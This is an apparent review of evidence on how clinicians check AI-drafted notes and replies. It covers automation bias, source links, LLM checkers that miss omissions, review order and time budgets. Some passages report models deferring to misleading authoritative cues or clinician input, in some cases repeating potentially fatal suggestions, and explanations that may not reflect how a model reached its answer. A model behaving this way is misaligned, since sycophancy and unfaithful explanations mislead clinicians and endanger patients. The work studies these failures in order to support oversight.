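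Misleading information in a case can cause several models to err at once. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested models on dental and facial imaging scenarios with misleading cues. When the cue seemed to come from an authority, the models' average stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A referral letter that confidently names the wrong diagnosis might have the same effect on every rating model.

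The Lahore rule for a green light is strict, since the average reaches 100% only if all three models are completely confident. That should keep wrong green lights rare. But a lot of correct advice probably gets an orange light, and clinicians who see orange most of the time may stop paying attention to it.

### Explanations that persuade

If an LLM gives reasons for its answer, a clinician can check them for flaws, but they are also more fluent text in favour of the answer. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of the literature on AI in medical education, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

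The form of an AI's explanation seems to matter a great deal. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 short cases with images. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which was an old model when the results appeared in April 2026. They left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

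| Output from GPT-4 | Accuracy compared with no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Matched a correct AI diagnosis | Matched a wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

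The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. For the list of five, a match means the radiologist gave the diagnosis listed first.

Radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses accepted a wrong one at least twice as often as those who saw only one. This is surprising because doctors make such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Length alone can't explain the difference, since the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step answers 189. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses that aren't on the list.

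One proposed explanation for the success of step-by-step reasoning is that it helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. The match rates support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the plain answer. Radiologists' answers matched about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and 25–31% when they saw hardly any explanation.

Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning and 75% when it gave a plain answer. Radiologists shown the reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not on the subset of cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses.

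These match rates depend on very few cases, because GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong in four to seven of the 20. The number differed between formats, so the groups didn't all see the same mistakes. A radiologist could also match a wrong diagnosis by making the same error independently.

The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital would learn little about which was safest by asking its doctors which they preferred. Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. In that case, a doctor who carefully checks the explanation is checking a justification made to fit the answer, not the process that produced it.

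### Highlights and links to the source

Highlights and source links give clinicians less to read than explanations do. Highlighting a dose increases the chance that a clinician looks at it, but a clinician who doesn't know the right dose still won't recognise a wrong one. A source link lets the clinician check the dose against the line in the transcript or record that it came from.

Checking a summary against a patient's notes is slow without source links. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians compared 13,290 statements from hospital-course summaries with the patients' notes. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that pace, one clinician would need more than an hour to check one of the AI-written summaries, which contained 30 simple statements. Labelling statements for research is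 slower than ordinary checking, but few clinicians could spend even a quarter of that time on one summary.

The evidence that access to the source helps reviewers catch more errors is mostly indirect. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, collected published figures for how often human reviewers detect errors. Reviewers caught between about 25% and 92% of errors, and the rate varied with the task and with their access to the source. The tasks with higher rates were also easier, so access to the source can't explain the whole difference. Even if having the document alongside helps, readers may not open a link to it. A fair test would give clinicians the same drafts with and without links, and record how often they clicked.

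Links can also mislead. A summary in the study by Chung and colleagues stated that doctors had intubated the patient (put in a breathing tube) because of worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes recorded that it was for a procedure. A link from that sentence to a nursing note would confirm that the intubation happened, and a hurried clinician might not notice that the reason was wrong. If clinicians treat the presence of a link as proof, it has the same effect as a confidence signal that wrongly marks a statement as correct. Showing the source sentence beside the statement would at least let them compare the two without clicking.

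The software should find no source for an invented statement such as "lungs clear", so it could highlight that sentence. This helps with errors in the text, but an omission leaves no sentence to highlight or link. Every statement in the note about the man with chest pain could have an accurate link even if the note left out his decision to stop the blood thinner. The links might even make the note look more thoroughly checked than it was.

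To help clinicians catch omissions, links have to run from the conversation to the note. The software would match each fact in the transcript to the note and show the clinician whatever was left over. Most of this would be small talk, repetition and details the clinician doesn't need in the note, so the software would also have to pick out what matters.

### A second model that checks the draft

With links, the clinician still does the comparing. An automatic checker does it for them and shows only the problems. Chung and colleagues built one for hospital-course summaries using Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. It works in four steps:

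1. An LLM splits the summary into simple statements that are either true or false.
2. It splits the patient's notes into facts in the same way and stores them in a database.
3. For each statement, the software retrieves the most relevant facts.
4. The LLM compares the statement with those facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed.

Chung and colleagues tested the checker on summaries for 100 patients from a public set of US intensive-care records. In their January 2025 preprint, the best version agreed with the clinicians' combined judgement on 92.7% of statements. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite 93.2% (92.3 to 94.0) from a 2026 version of the work.

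Individual clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5% of statements, and Chung and colleagues suggest that the checker is therefore better at this than the average clinician. But the comparison favours the checker, because its score measures agreement with a majority verdict, which reduces the effect of individual errors, while the clinicians' score measures agreement with one another. A single clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with one colleague.

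It is also easier for a checker to reach high agreement with clinicians when most statements are correct. In the summary with the intubation error, the checker labeled 27 of the 30 statements as supported. If clinicians agreed with those labels, a checker that approved every statement would match the clinicians 90% of the time. The share of unsupported statements that a checker finds is more useful to a hospital.

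Clinicians often disagree about which statements are unsupported, which makes it hard to measure whether these errors are caught. Among statements that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", agreement was only 31–34%. That figure is low partly because it leaves out statements no clinician objected to, but it still means researchers lack a reliable standard for identifying the errors they most want to catch.

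Some of the disagreement is about whether inferences count as errors. If a patient mentions her insulin pump and the note lists diabetes, the entry is reasonable even though nobody said "diabetes". Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that many checks demand explicit evidence in the transcript and so wrongly treat such inferences as errors. Fox and colleagues report that counting reasonable inferences as supported changed the share of content flagged in their notes by a factor of nearly four. Vachhani and colleagues work for a vendor, which has an interest in lower error rates, but clinicians who got that many false alarms would soon ignore them.

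The number of problems a checker reports also depends on its instructions. In their audit of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues had a model review possible errors that earlier searches had found. Given the same evidence, it confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. A hospital setting up a checker therefore has to choose between more false alarms and more missed errors.

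The source also limits a checker's accuracy. If the patient's record contains an old error, or the transcript has a misheard word, the checker will find support for a false statement.

### Why checkers miss omissions

Researchers have studied omissions much less than hallucinations. In *Dont ignore omissions*, Reiter (2026) found about five times as many papers on hallucination as on omission in an early 2024 copy of the main archive of language-technology research. He also cites a 2025 study of LLM recommendations for 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases, the LLM gave a response that could cause serious harm, and omissions made up 76% of those responses.

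In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of visit notes, each with one intact note and one containing a single error. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202. They then tested eight versions of the usual kind of checker, an LLM that reads the transcript and the note and gives a verdict or a score. The versions differed in what the LLM had to check, how it answered, and how many times they asked it.

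The first measure was how often the checker rated the flawed note below the intact one, where 0.5 is chance. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Two versions retested with a Gemini model were also weak on omissions.

In practice there is no intact copy to compare with, and the checkers did worse on single notes. The version that did best in the paired test flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact notes. Two versions that had to answer yes or no about completeness flagged 40–42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of intact ones. Asking those checkers to look for missing information mainly made them more likely to flag any note, complete or not.

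The researchers' explanation is that the model can check a false statement against the transcript, but the question "is anything missing?" doesn't direct it to anything specific. They got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note.

Two automatic methods checked the notes for missing facts. The first uses a sequence of separate steps to list the facts without seeing the note, grade how serious it would be to lose each one, and flag the note if a critical fact is missing. The second uses one long prompt that tells a model to list and check the facts itself and lets it reason at length. On the constructed notes, the separate steps cost about 45 cents per note and the single prompt about 5 cents.

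| Method | Constructed notes: omissions caught / false alarms | Commercial scribe notes: omissions caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight standard versions | 8.3% / 6.5% | 29.9% / 9.8% |
| Separate steps | 24.6% / 2.7% | 51.7% / 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% / 6.2% | 85.1% / 44.2% |
| Single prompt, stricter cut-off | – | 32.2% / 5.2% |

The commercial notes came from three scribe products that Fox and colleagues ran on recorded and scripted consultations. False alarms rose steeply on these notes, partly because the notes left out more facts overall. Some of the false alarms may also have been real omissions that the earlier audit hadn't counted. With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt caught slightly more omissions than the best standard version, with about half the false alarms. A hospital would have to set the cut-off using its own notes, since the cut-off set on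 the constructed notes failed completely on the commercial ones.

The single prompt gives only a score, so the clinician has to reread the whole note to find what is missing. The separate steps identify the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so a clinician can check it in seconds. In 34 of the 45 scribe notes where the separate steps correctly flagged an omission, they identified the same fact the audit had found.

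The separate steps caught none of the 57 cases in which a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, and the single prompt caught four. Less information is lost in such notes, but a doctor who reads only the allergy list will still miss an allergy that appears only in the plan. The scoring behind the separate steps was also poor at detecting false statements, because inventing a finding doesn't remove any of the facts on its list. A hospital using the separate steps would need another checker for unsupported statements.

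These results, from August 2026, have some limitations. Fox and colleagues ran the eight standard versions without extra reasoning time. When they retested one version with it, that version improved but still did worse than the fact-by-fact method. Clinicians outside the research group haven't confirmed that a good note needed the removed facts. The automatic checker that Fox and colleagues use in their own production work also did poorly on omissions here. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, by Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, offers another approach, a low-cost omission detector.

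Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. In Biro and colleagues' portal-message simulation, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But the simulation had only four planted errors, and physicians could tell from medical knowledge alone that an urgent warning was missing. That knowledge wouldn't help a doctor remember that a patient had mentioned stopping a blood thinner.

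Whether a checker helps overall depends on how clinicians treat the notes it doesn't flag. In the audit, about 15% of scribe notes had a verified omission, or 154 in every 1,000. The single prompt with the stricter cut-off would flag 50 of those 154, along with 44 notes that had no omission. The other 104 notes with omissions would reach the clinician without a flag.

If clinicians fixed nine in ten of the flagged notes with omissions and stopped looking for omissions anywhere else, they would fix 45 of the 154. Clinicians who had been catching a quarter of omissions without help would have fixed about 38, so the checker would help slightly even if they stopped looking elsewhere. Clinicians who had been catching 60% would have fixed 92, so the checker would halve the number they fixed.

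## Order, time and responsibility in the review workflow

Warnings, links and checkers change what clinicians see during a review. A hospital can also change when clinicians form their own judgement, how much time they have to check the text, and which of them checks it.

### Which opinion comes first

Most AI drafting tools produce the draft before the clinician starts work. Clinicians who read it before forming their own view may anchor on it, giving too much weight to the first answer they see. Forming a view first gives them something to compare the draft with.

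Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared consulting AI before and after making a diagnosis in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. In December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians spent an hour on up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues had used. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could read the model's analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered first using ordinary reference sources, gave the model the case and their answers, and then kept or revised those answers.

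| Measure | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Score before seeing the AI's analysis | – | 75% |
| Final score | 85% | 82% |
| Time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Cases where the AI listed all three of the physician's own first diagnoses (29 sampled per group) | 3% | 48% |

The 3-point difference in final scores could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps alone.

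This result doesn't show that physicians catch more errors when they read the AI's answer first. The researchers planted no errors, and the model alone scored close to 90%, so physicians could raise their scores just by agreeing with it more often. The groups also differed in more than order, because the tool automatically showed the AI-second group a summary of where the physician and the model disagreed, while the AI-first group had to ask for it. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's answers before they saw the AI's, so some of their later gain may have come from looking at the case twice.

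Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, separated the effects of right and wrong advice. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw an image-reading AI's answers from the start, and eight had to record their own first. On the findings that radiologists were least likely to dispute, accuracy was as follows:

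| AI's answer | AI shown from the start | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Taken at face value, answering first lowers accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and raises it by 4 when the AI is wrong, so it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings. The differences are small enough to be chance, and the calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. Still, it shows why a workflow that protects people from bad advice can lower their average accuracy when most of the advice is good.

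Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output later revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those where they and the AI had disagreed. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, which limits what they can learn from the AI.

### When the clinician steers the AI

The last row of the table from Everett and colleagues' trial shows another drawback of having the clinician answer first. When physicians gave the model their answers along with the case, it was far more likely to list the same diagnoses, despite instructions to disregard their input. A physician might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation when the model is partly repeating what they typed.

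In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published case records. They gave each model the case alone, then the case with a simulated clinician's reasoning. In one version of that reasoning, the list of diagnoses left out the correct one and the proposed next steps included harmful ones.

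The misleading input reduced how often the models included the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, dropped 29.8 points. GPT-5 dropped 10.4 points without extra reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 26% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

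Newer models resist misleading input better, but software designers don't have to rely on that. The software could have the model analyse the case independently while the clinician writes an answer, and only then exchange the two. An ambient scribe already works roughly like this if the clinician writes a separate note, because the scribe drafts from the recording.

### Students who wrote their own note first

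*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026) studied students at Yale School of Medicine who wrote their own visit notes before reading an AI-generated one. In May 2025, all 104 first-year students examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note. Abridge, a commercial ambient scribe, produced another from a recording of the visit. Forty-seven students volunteered to read the scribe's note and submit a revised version of their own. Senior students then scored ten parts of each note without knowing which version they were reading.

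Only the chief complaint, the line that gives the reason for the visit, got noticeably worse. Its average score fell from 69 to 60 out of 100. The scoring scale required this line to say how long the symptoms had lasted, but only 8 of the 47 AI notes included this there. Some students had apparently replaced a complete line with the scribe's shorter one. The result is borderline (p = 0.05), and if the ten comparisons were independent, there was roughly a 40% chance of at least one such result by luck alone.

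The students may have handled the scribe's omissions well because they had already written down the missing facts. A student who had recorded that the invented patient stopped his blood thinner would lose that fact only by deleting it, but a doctor who starts from a scribe's draft without it has to remember it and add it. The same omission is therefore much more dangerous when the scribe's note is the first draft.

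The study can't measure this difference, because no students started from the AI note. It also didn't count the errors in the AI notes, so it can't give the share that students caught. The students had up to 48 hours to revise a single note, far longer than a doctor with a full clinic has. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* acknowledges that its results don't extend to workflows in which clinicians edit the AI's draft from the start.

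Requiring every clinician to write a full note would also defeat the purpose of the scribe. A lighter version might ask doctors to enter any medication changes and the plan from memory before they open the draft, then show them which of those entries the draft lacks. This would target omissions and might take 20 seconds, but it needs testing.

### Steps that force people to think

Asking clinicians for their own answer before showing them the AI's answer is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Other examples are checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

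Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. Some workers saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer before seeing it, click to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

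| Outcome | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who had them still did worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the steps, so people with a forcing step, who did better when the AI was wrong, must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply roughly 67% accuracy on correct suggestions with a forcing step and 72% without one.

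Participants rated the versions with forcing steps as more complex. They also tended to do worse when the system's suggestions were wrong if they liked and trusted it more, which is another reason not to choose a design based on staff preference. Forcing steps helped people less if they didn't enjoy effortful thinking.

The participants were members of the public choosing ingredients, so the size of the effect may be quite different for clinicians. The task also gave participants the information they needed to answer, but a pause can't tell a doctor which medicines a patient takes.

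### When the review happens, and under how much pressure

Clinicians should ideally check the note soon after a visit, while they still remember it well. They could review each note before the next patient comes in, but that is the busiest point of the day. Saving all the notes for the evening relieves that pressure, but by then clinicians remember less of each visit.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) examined how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They had a time limit for half of the images in each round.

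When using the AI, the experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one about 7% of the time. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger and increased the weight the experts gave the AI's number. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The finding about larger errors is hard to apply to text, where a clinician usually either leaves a false statement in or removes it. The greater weight given to the AI's answer is more relevant, because a rushed clinician could rely on the draft for a point they would normally check. The NYU residents, who had three minutes to edit each hospital summary, may have been in that position.

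### Longer reading, same reply time

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 study of 10,679 replies to patients by 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. The researchers randomly assigned 52 physicians who had volunteered to get GPT-4 drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who didn't get them.

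| Outcome | Change with AI drafts (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Time reading before starting a reply | +21.8% (5.2 to 41.0) |
| Time from starting a reply to sending it | −5.9% (−16.6 to 6.2) |
| Length of the reply | +17.9% (10.1 to 26.2) |

Physicians spent longer reading, and any saving in reply time was too small to distinguish from chance. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest the extra time might come from reading two texts or looking for hallucinations.

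In the group that got drafts immediately, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, which probably left little time for checking the draft. At four words a second, a person can read about 20 words in five seconds, and the two physician-edited drafts that the paper prints in full have 103 and 160. Many physicians must have skimmed the draft, ignored it, or read it properly only after starting their reply. The logs record when a physician opened a message and clicked a button, so they can't be used to tell checking from ordinary reading.

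One participant who liked the drafts still wrote of a "worry about inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload."

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians at a Dutch hospital who kept a substantial part of a GPT-4 draft spent a median of 53 seconds reading, compared with 34 for those who started from a blank reply. They then spent 74 seconds on the reply, compared with 88 for the blank-reply group. Total times were almost the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the two groups may have differed.

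### A time budget for checking

Whether a clinician can check a draft and still save time depends on a simple sum:

time left = writing time saved − extra reading time − (statements checked × time per check)

For the Dutch replies, the draft saved 14 seconds of writing but added 19 seconds of reading, a net loss of 5 seconds. Going by the medians for total time, it saved 4 seconds. Either way, the draft saved almost no time, even without a further check against the record. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* cites a workload of up to 20 messages and 50 minutes in the inbox a day. An extra minute of checking per message would add up to 20 minutes a day.

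Visit notes take longer to write, so a scribe may leave more time for checking. In a hypothetical example, a scribe saves a doctor four minutes on a note, after accounting for ordinary reading and editing. The note has 20 statements, and looking one up in the transcript or record takes 15 seconds, or 5 seconds if the software shows the source beside it. At a normal speaking pace, the 20-minute consultation produces a transcript of about 3,000 words.

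| What the doctor checks | Time needed | Left from the 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The five riskiest statements, looked up | 75 seconds | 165 seconds |
| All 20 statements, with sources alongside | 100 seconds | 140 seconds |
| All 20 statements, looked up | 300 seconds | −60 seconds |
| The whole transcript, to find omissions | 750 seconds | −510 seconds |

With these numbers, checking every statement takes longer than the scribe saved if each check takes more than 12 seconds. The clinicians who labelled statements for Chung and colleagues took about 2.4 minutes each, and even a tenth of that would be too long. Source links could make checking every statement fast enough to be worthwhile, but a full search for omissions would take three times as long as the scribe saved.

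A hospital that expects both careful review and a large time saving has to decide which parts of the note doctors should check carefully. It also has to leave them time to do so. If managers fill the four minutes with more appointments, doctors will have to do even the 75-second check during their breaks or evenings.

### Reviewers who weren't there

The time budget is realistic only if the reviewer knows where to look. A doctor who saw the patient may recognise a wrong statement immediately, while a colleague covering the inbox has to look it up. Covering doctors may also find drafts most useful. One physician in the study by Tai-Seale and colleagues used them most when covering for colleagues whose patients they knew less well. This is only one comment, but it raises the worry that clinicians rely on drafts most when they have the least information to check them.

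Nurses handle many patient messages, and early pilots suggest that they like the drafts more than doctors do. In one US pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, nurses were more likely than physicians or medical assistants to recommend the tool, and over 90% of the nurses believed it improved efficiency, empathy and tone, though there were only 12 of them. In another pilot, the share of drafts that clinicians used roughly doubled after 17 nurses joined the original 27 physicians.

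Hu and colleagues don't report how often reviewers caught errors in either pilot, so the higher use could reflect drafts that suit nurses' messages, less critical reading, or both. A nurse who handles repeat prescriptions every day may spot a mistake in the instructions faster than a doctor would, but might need to pass on a draft about a new symptom. Assigning reviewers by type of message therefore makes more sense than giving the whole inbox to one profession.

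On a ward, the trainee often knows the patient better, while the supervisor knows more medicine. Having both review the text could catch more types of error, as long as each actually reads it.

At UC San Diego, the software by default added a line telling patients that the named doctor had reviewed and edited the message. Like a signature, that line shows who is responsible but not whether the doctor checked the message.

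### Whether a second signature adds a second check

If two reviewers work independently, their combined catch rate is

1 − (1 − first reviewer's rate) × (1 − second reviewer's rate)

where the second rate covers the errors that the first reviewer left. The benefit depends on how each of them responds to the other, as these invented cases show:

| Arrangement | First reviewer catches | Second catches, of what is left | Combined |
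|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 50% | – | 50% |
| Two careful reviewers with different strengths | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Two reviewers who each rely on the other | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| Two careful reviewers who miss the same errors | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the third arrangement, two people do little better than one careful person. An outsider can't tell it from the second arrangement, because both produce a document with two signatures.

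Biro and colleagues' simulation measured how well individual physicians reviewed AI drafts, so it can't show which of these arrangements is most realistic. The closest substitute is evidence on double-checking older kinds of clinical text. In Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated notes, the signing physicians removed about half of the clinically significant errors that transcriptionists had left, so a second check can find errors that a skilled first reviewer missed.

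The transcriptionists in that study worked from the dictation, while the physicians knew the patient and what they had meant to say. Two doctors reading the same AI draft without the transcript would have much more similar information, with similar gaps. The dictation study had no physicians who signed drafts that a transcriptionist hadn't corrected, so it can't show whether physicians checked less carefully because a transcriptionist had gone first. There is some reason to expect this, since Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

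Handovers between hospital doctors offer a more natural second check. Syfrah (2025), an entry on a clinical trials website, describes a handover process at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals in which doctors finishing a run of shifts can have an LLM draft their handover. They must review and edit the draft, and the doctor taking over then rates its quality within three days. The incoming doctor will soon look after the same patients, so they have a reason to read closely and a chance to discover what was wrong. The listed outcomes are time, workload and quality ratings. Also asking incoming doctors to record specific errors would give some idea of what the first reviewers missed.

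The order of work can also affect whether clinicians informally consult a colleague. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They may have felt surer of an answer they had already committed to. A hospital that asks clinicians to answer first could see fewer of these consultations, so it might want a separate rule for when a disagreement goes to a colleague.

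### How much friction is worth adding

Adding friction (anything that slows the user down) to AI review could help clinicians catch errors. They miss many when they can accept a draft with one click, and forcing steps reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Friction may also add little time. Radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study averaged about 190 seconds per image whether the AI came first or second. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI-second group took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

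The AI-second group also provides some evidence against adding friction to the workflow. Six of its 43 physicians departed from the procedure on at least one case, for example by giving the model the case without their own answers, even though they were in a paid one-hour session with a researcher available to help. Clinicians with a full inbox would have more reason to take shortcuts, such as typing a single letter into a compulsory box.

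Adding friction to the review may also take away some of what clinicians value in the tool. Guo and colleagues found that AI-drafted replies did not consistently save time, but that many clinicians felt less burdened. If the main benefit is having to think less about how to start a reply, a step designed to make clinicians think more will reduce it.

An extra step, like review in general, is also less useful when drafts are rarely wrong. Suppose a 20-second step raises the catch rate from 33% to 50%. Over 1,000 drafts, it takes about five and a half hours. If the drafts contain 200 errors, clinicians catch 34 more of them, spending about ten minutes per additional error caught. If they contain 20 errors, clinicians catch between three and four more, spending over an hour and a half on each.

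Using the step only on drafts that are more likely to contain errors would reduce the time spent per extra error caught. If half of the 20 errors were in the 100 drafts that mention a medication change, using the step only on those drafts would take about 20 minutes per extra error caught. A hospital would first need to know where its tool's errors are, and it would have to accept a lighter check of the other drafts.

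The step must also suit the reviewer. Before reading the note, a doctor who has just seen the patient might benefit from a prompt to recall what changed. A covering doctor has nothing to recall, so looking at the medication list would be a better use of the same 20 seconds.

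## Error rates drawn from clinicians' edits and reports

A hospital that wants clinicians to check the riskiest drafts most carefully has to know where its tool makes errors. Much of the evidence from live use comes from the clinicians' own edits, survey ratings and error reports.

Hospitals rely on clinicians' edits and reports partly because they take little effort to collect. Software logs edits automatically, and physicians in one pilot needed a median of 38 seconds to enter a rating, far less than it takes to compare a draft with its source. Clinicians also know what happened in the visit, so they can recognise errors that an outsider might miss.

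Edits, ratings and reports are good for learning what kinds of error a tool makes but much worse for estimating how many it makes, because they leave out every error the clinician didn't notice and include many things that aren't errors.

| Measure | What it counts | Errors it misses | What it can wrongly count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | Words the clinician changed | Errors the clinician didn't notice or didn't bother to fix | Changes of style or format, and facts that nobody said aloud |
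| Ratings | Problems noticed in the drafts that clinicians rated | Unnoticed errors, and all errors in unrated drafts | Differences of opinion about what belongs in a note |
| Error reports | Problems that clinicians noticed and described | Unnoticed errors, and errors corrected without a report | Feature requests and complaints about wording |

### Ratings from 31 physicians at UC Davis

UC Davis Health, a hospital group in Sacramento, piloted an ambient scribe in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 volunteer physicians used it for 7,545 notes. The project team asked each physician to rate 20 drafts. The physicians rated 356, or 57% of the number requested and 4.7% of all the notes.

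Physicians checked each draft for four types of problem and scored the harm it could do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

| Problem | Share of the 356 notes | Notes with a score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% (64) | 7 |
| Hallucination (never discussed) | 11.5% (41) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (discussed, but recorded or attributed wrongly) | 9.3% (33) | 5 |
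| Bias | 1.1% (4) | 2 |

At least one problem appeared in 32% of the notes, and 19 notes (5.3%) had one that scored 4 or 5. In one of these, the scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan. In another, it left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

If the whole pilot had the same share of serious problems, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained one. The ratings can't show how many of these reached the signed record, because physicians rated the drafts and nobody counted errors in the final notes.

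The 18% for omissions could be too low or too high. Physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, without systematically comparing it with the recording, so they could easily have forgotten the same facts that the scribe left out. But the survey defined an omission as anything the physician would have included when writing the note alone, which covers personal preference as well as clinically relevant facts. Of the 64 omissions, 28 got the lowest harm score above zero.

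### Notes rated perfect and rewritten anyway

The scribe's vendor also measured how much physicians changed the drafts. It counted the words added, deleted or replaced and divided that count by the length of the final note. Technical problems limited the note-level data to 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

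The ear, nose and throat doctors edited their drafts heavily but gave them higher ratings, which would be unexpected if editing mainly reflected errors.

| Specialty | Median quality score, out of 4 | Lowest score | Median share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 4.0 | 1.8 | 8.3% |
| Internal medicine | 4.0 | 1.4 | 9.5% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 4.0 | 4.0 | 34.4% |

They found nothing wrong in any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed about a third of the words in a different set of only 21 notes. Still, they were probably mostly fitting the text to the way they write notes. The family doctors edited far less even though some of their drafts had serious problems.

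An unedited note is just as ambiguous, because the draft may have been correct or the physician may not have read it. If the 143 unedited notes had problems as often as the rated ones, about 46 of them went into the record with at least one problem. The true number is probably lower, since good drafts need less editing, but we can't tell from the editing data how much lower.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health in which 79 clinicians generated more than 25,600 notes with the Abridge scribe between December 2024 and February 2025. In a survey, they reviewed 494 of the drafts (about 2%) and judged that 104 (21.1%) needed no editing. This is more informative than a log of unedited notes, because someone had at least considered whether each draft needed changes, but it still depends on what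 they noticed.

The clinicians also rated accuracy on a five-point scale, and 84.6% of the drafts got a 4 or 5. These ratings can't be converted into errors per draft, because a 4 could mean that the draft had one wrong dose or that the clinician never gives full marks.

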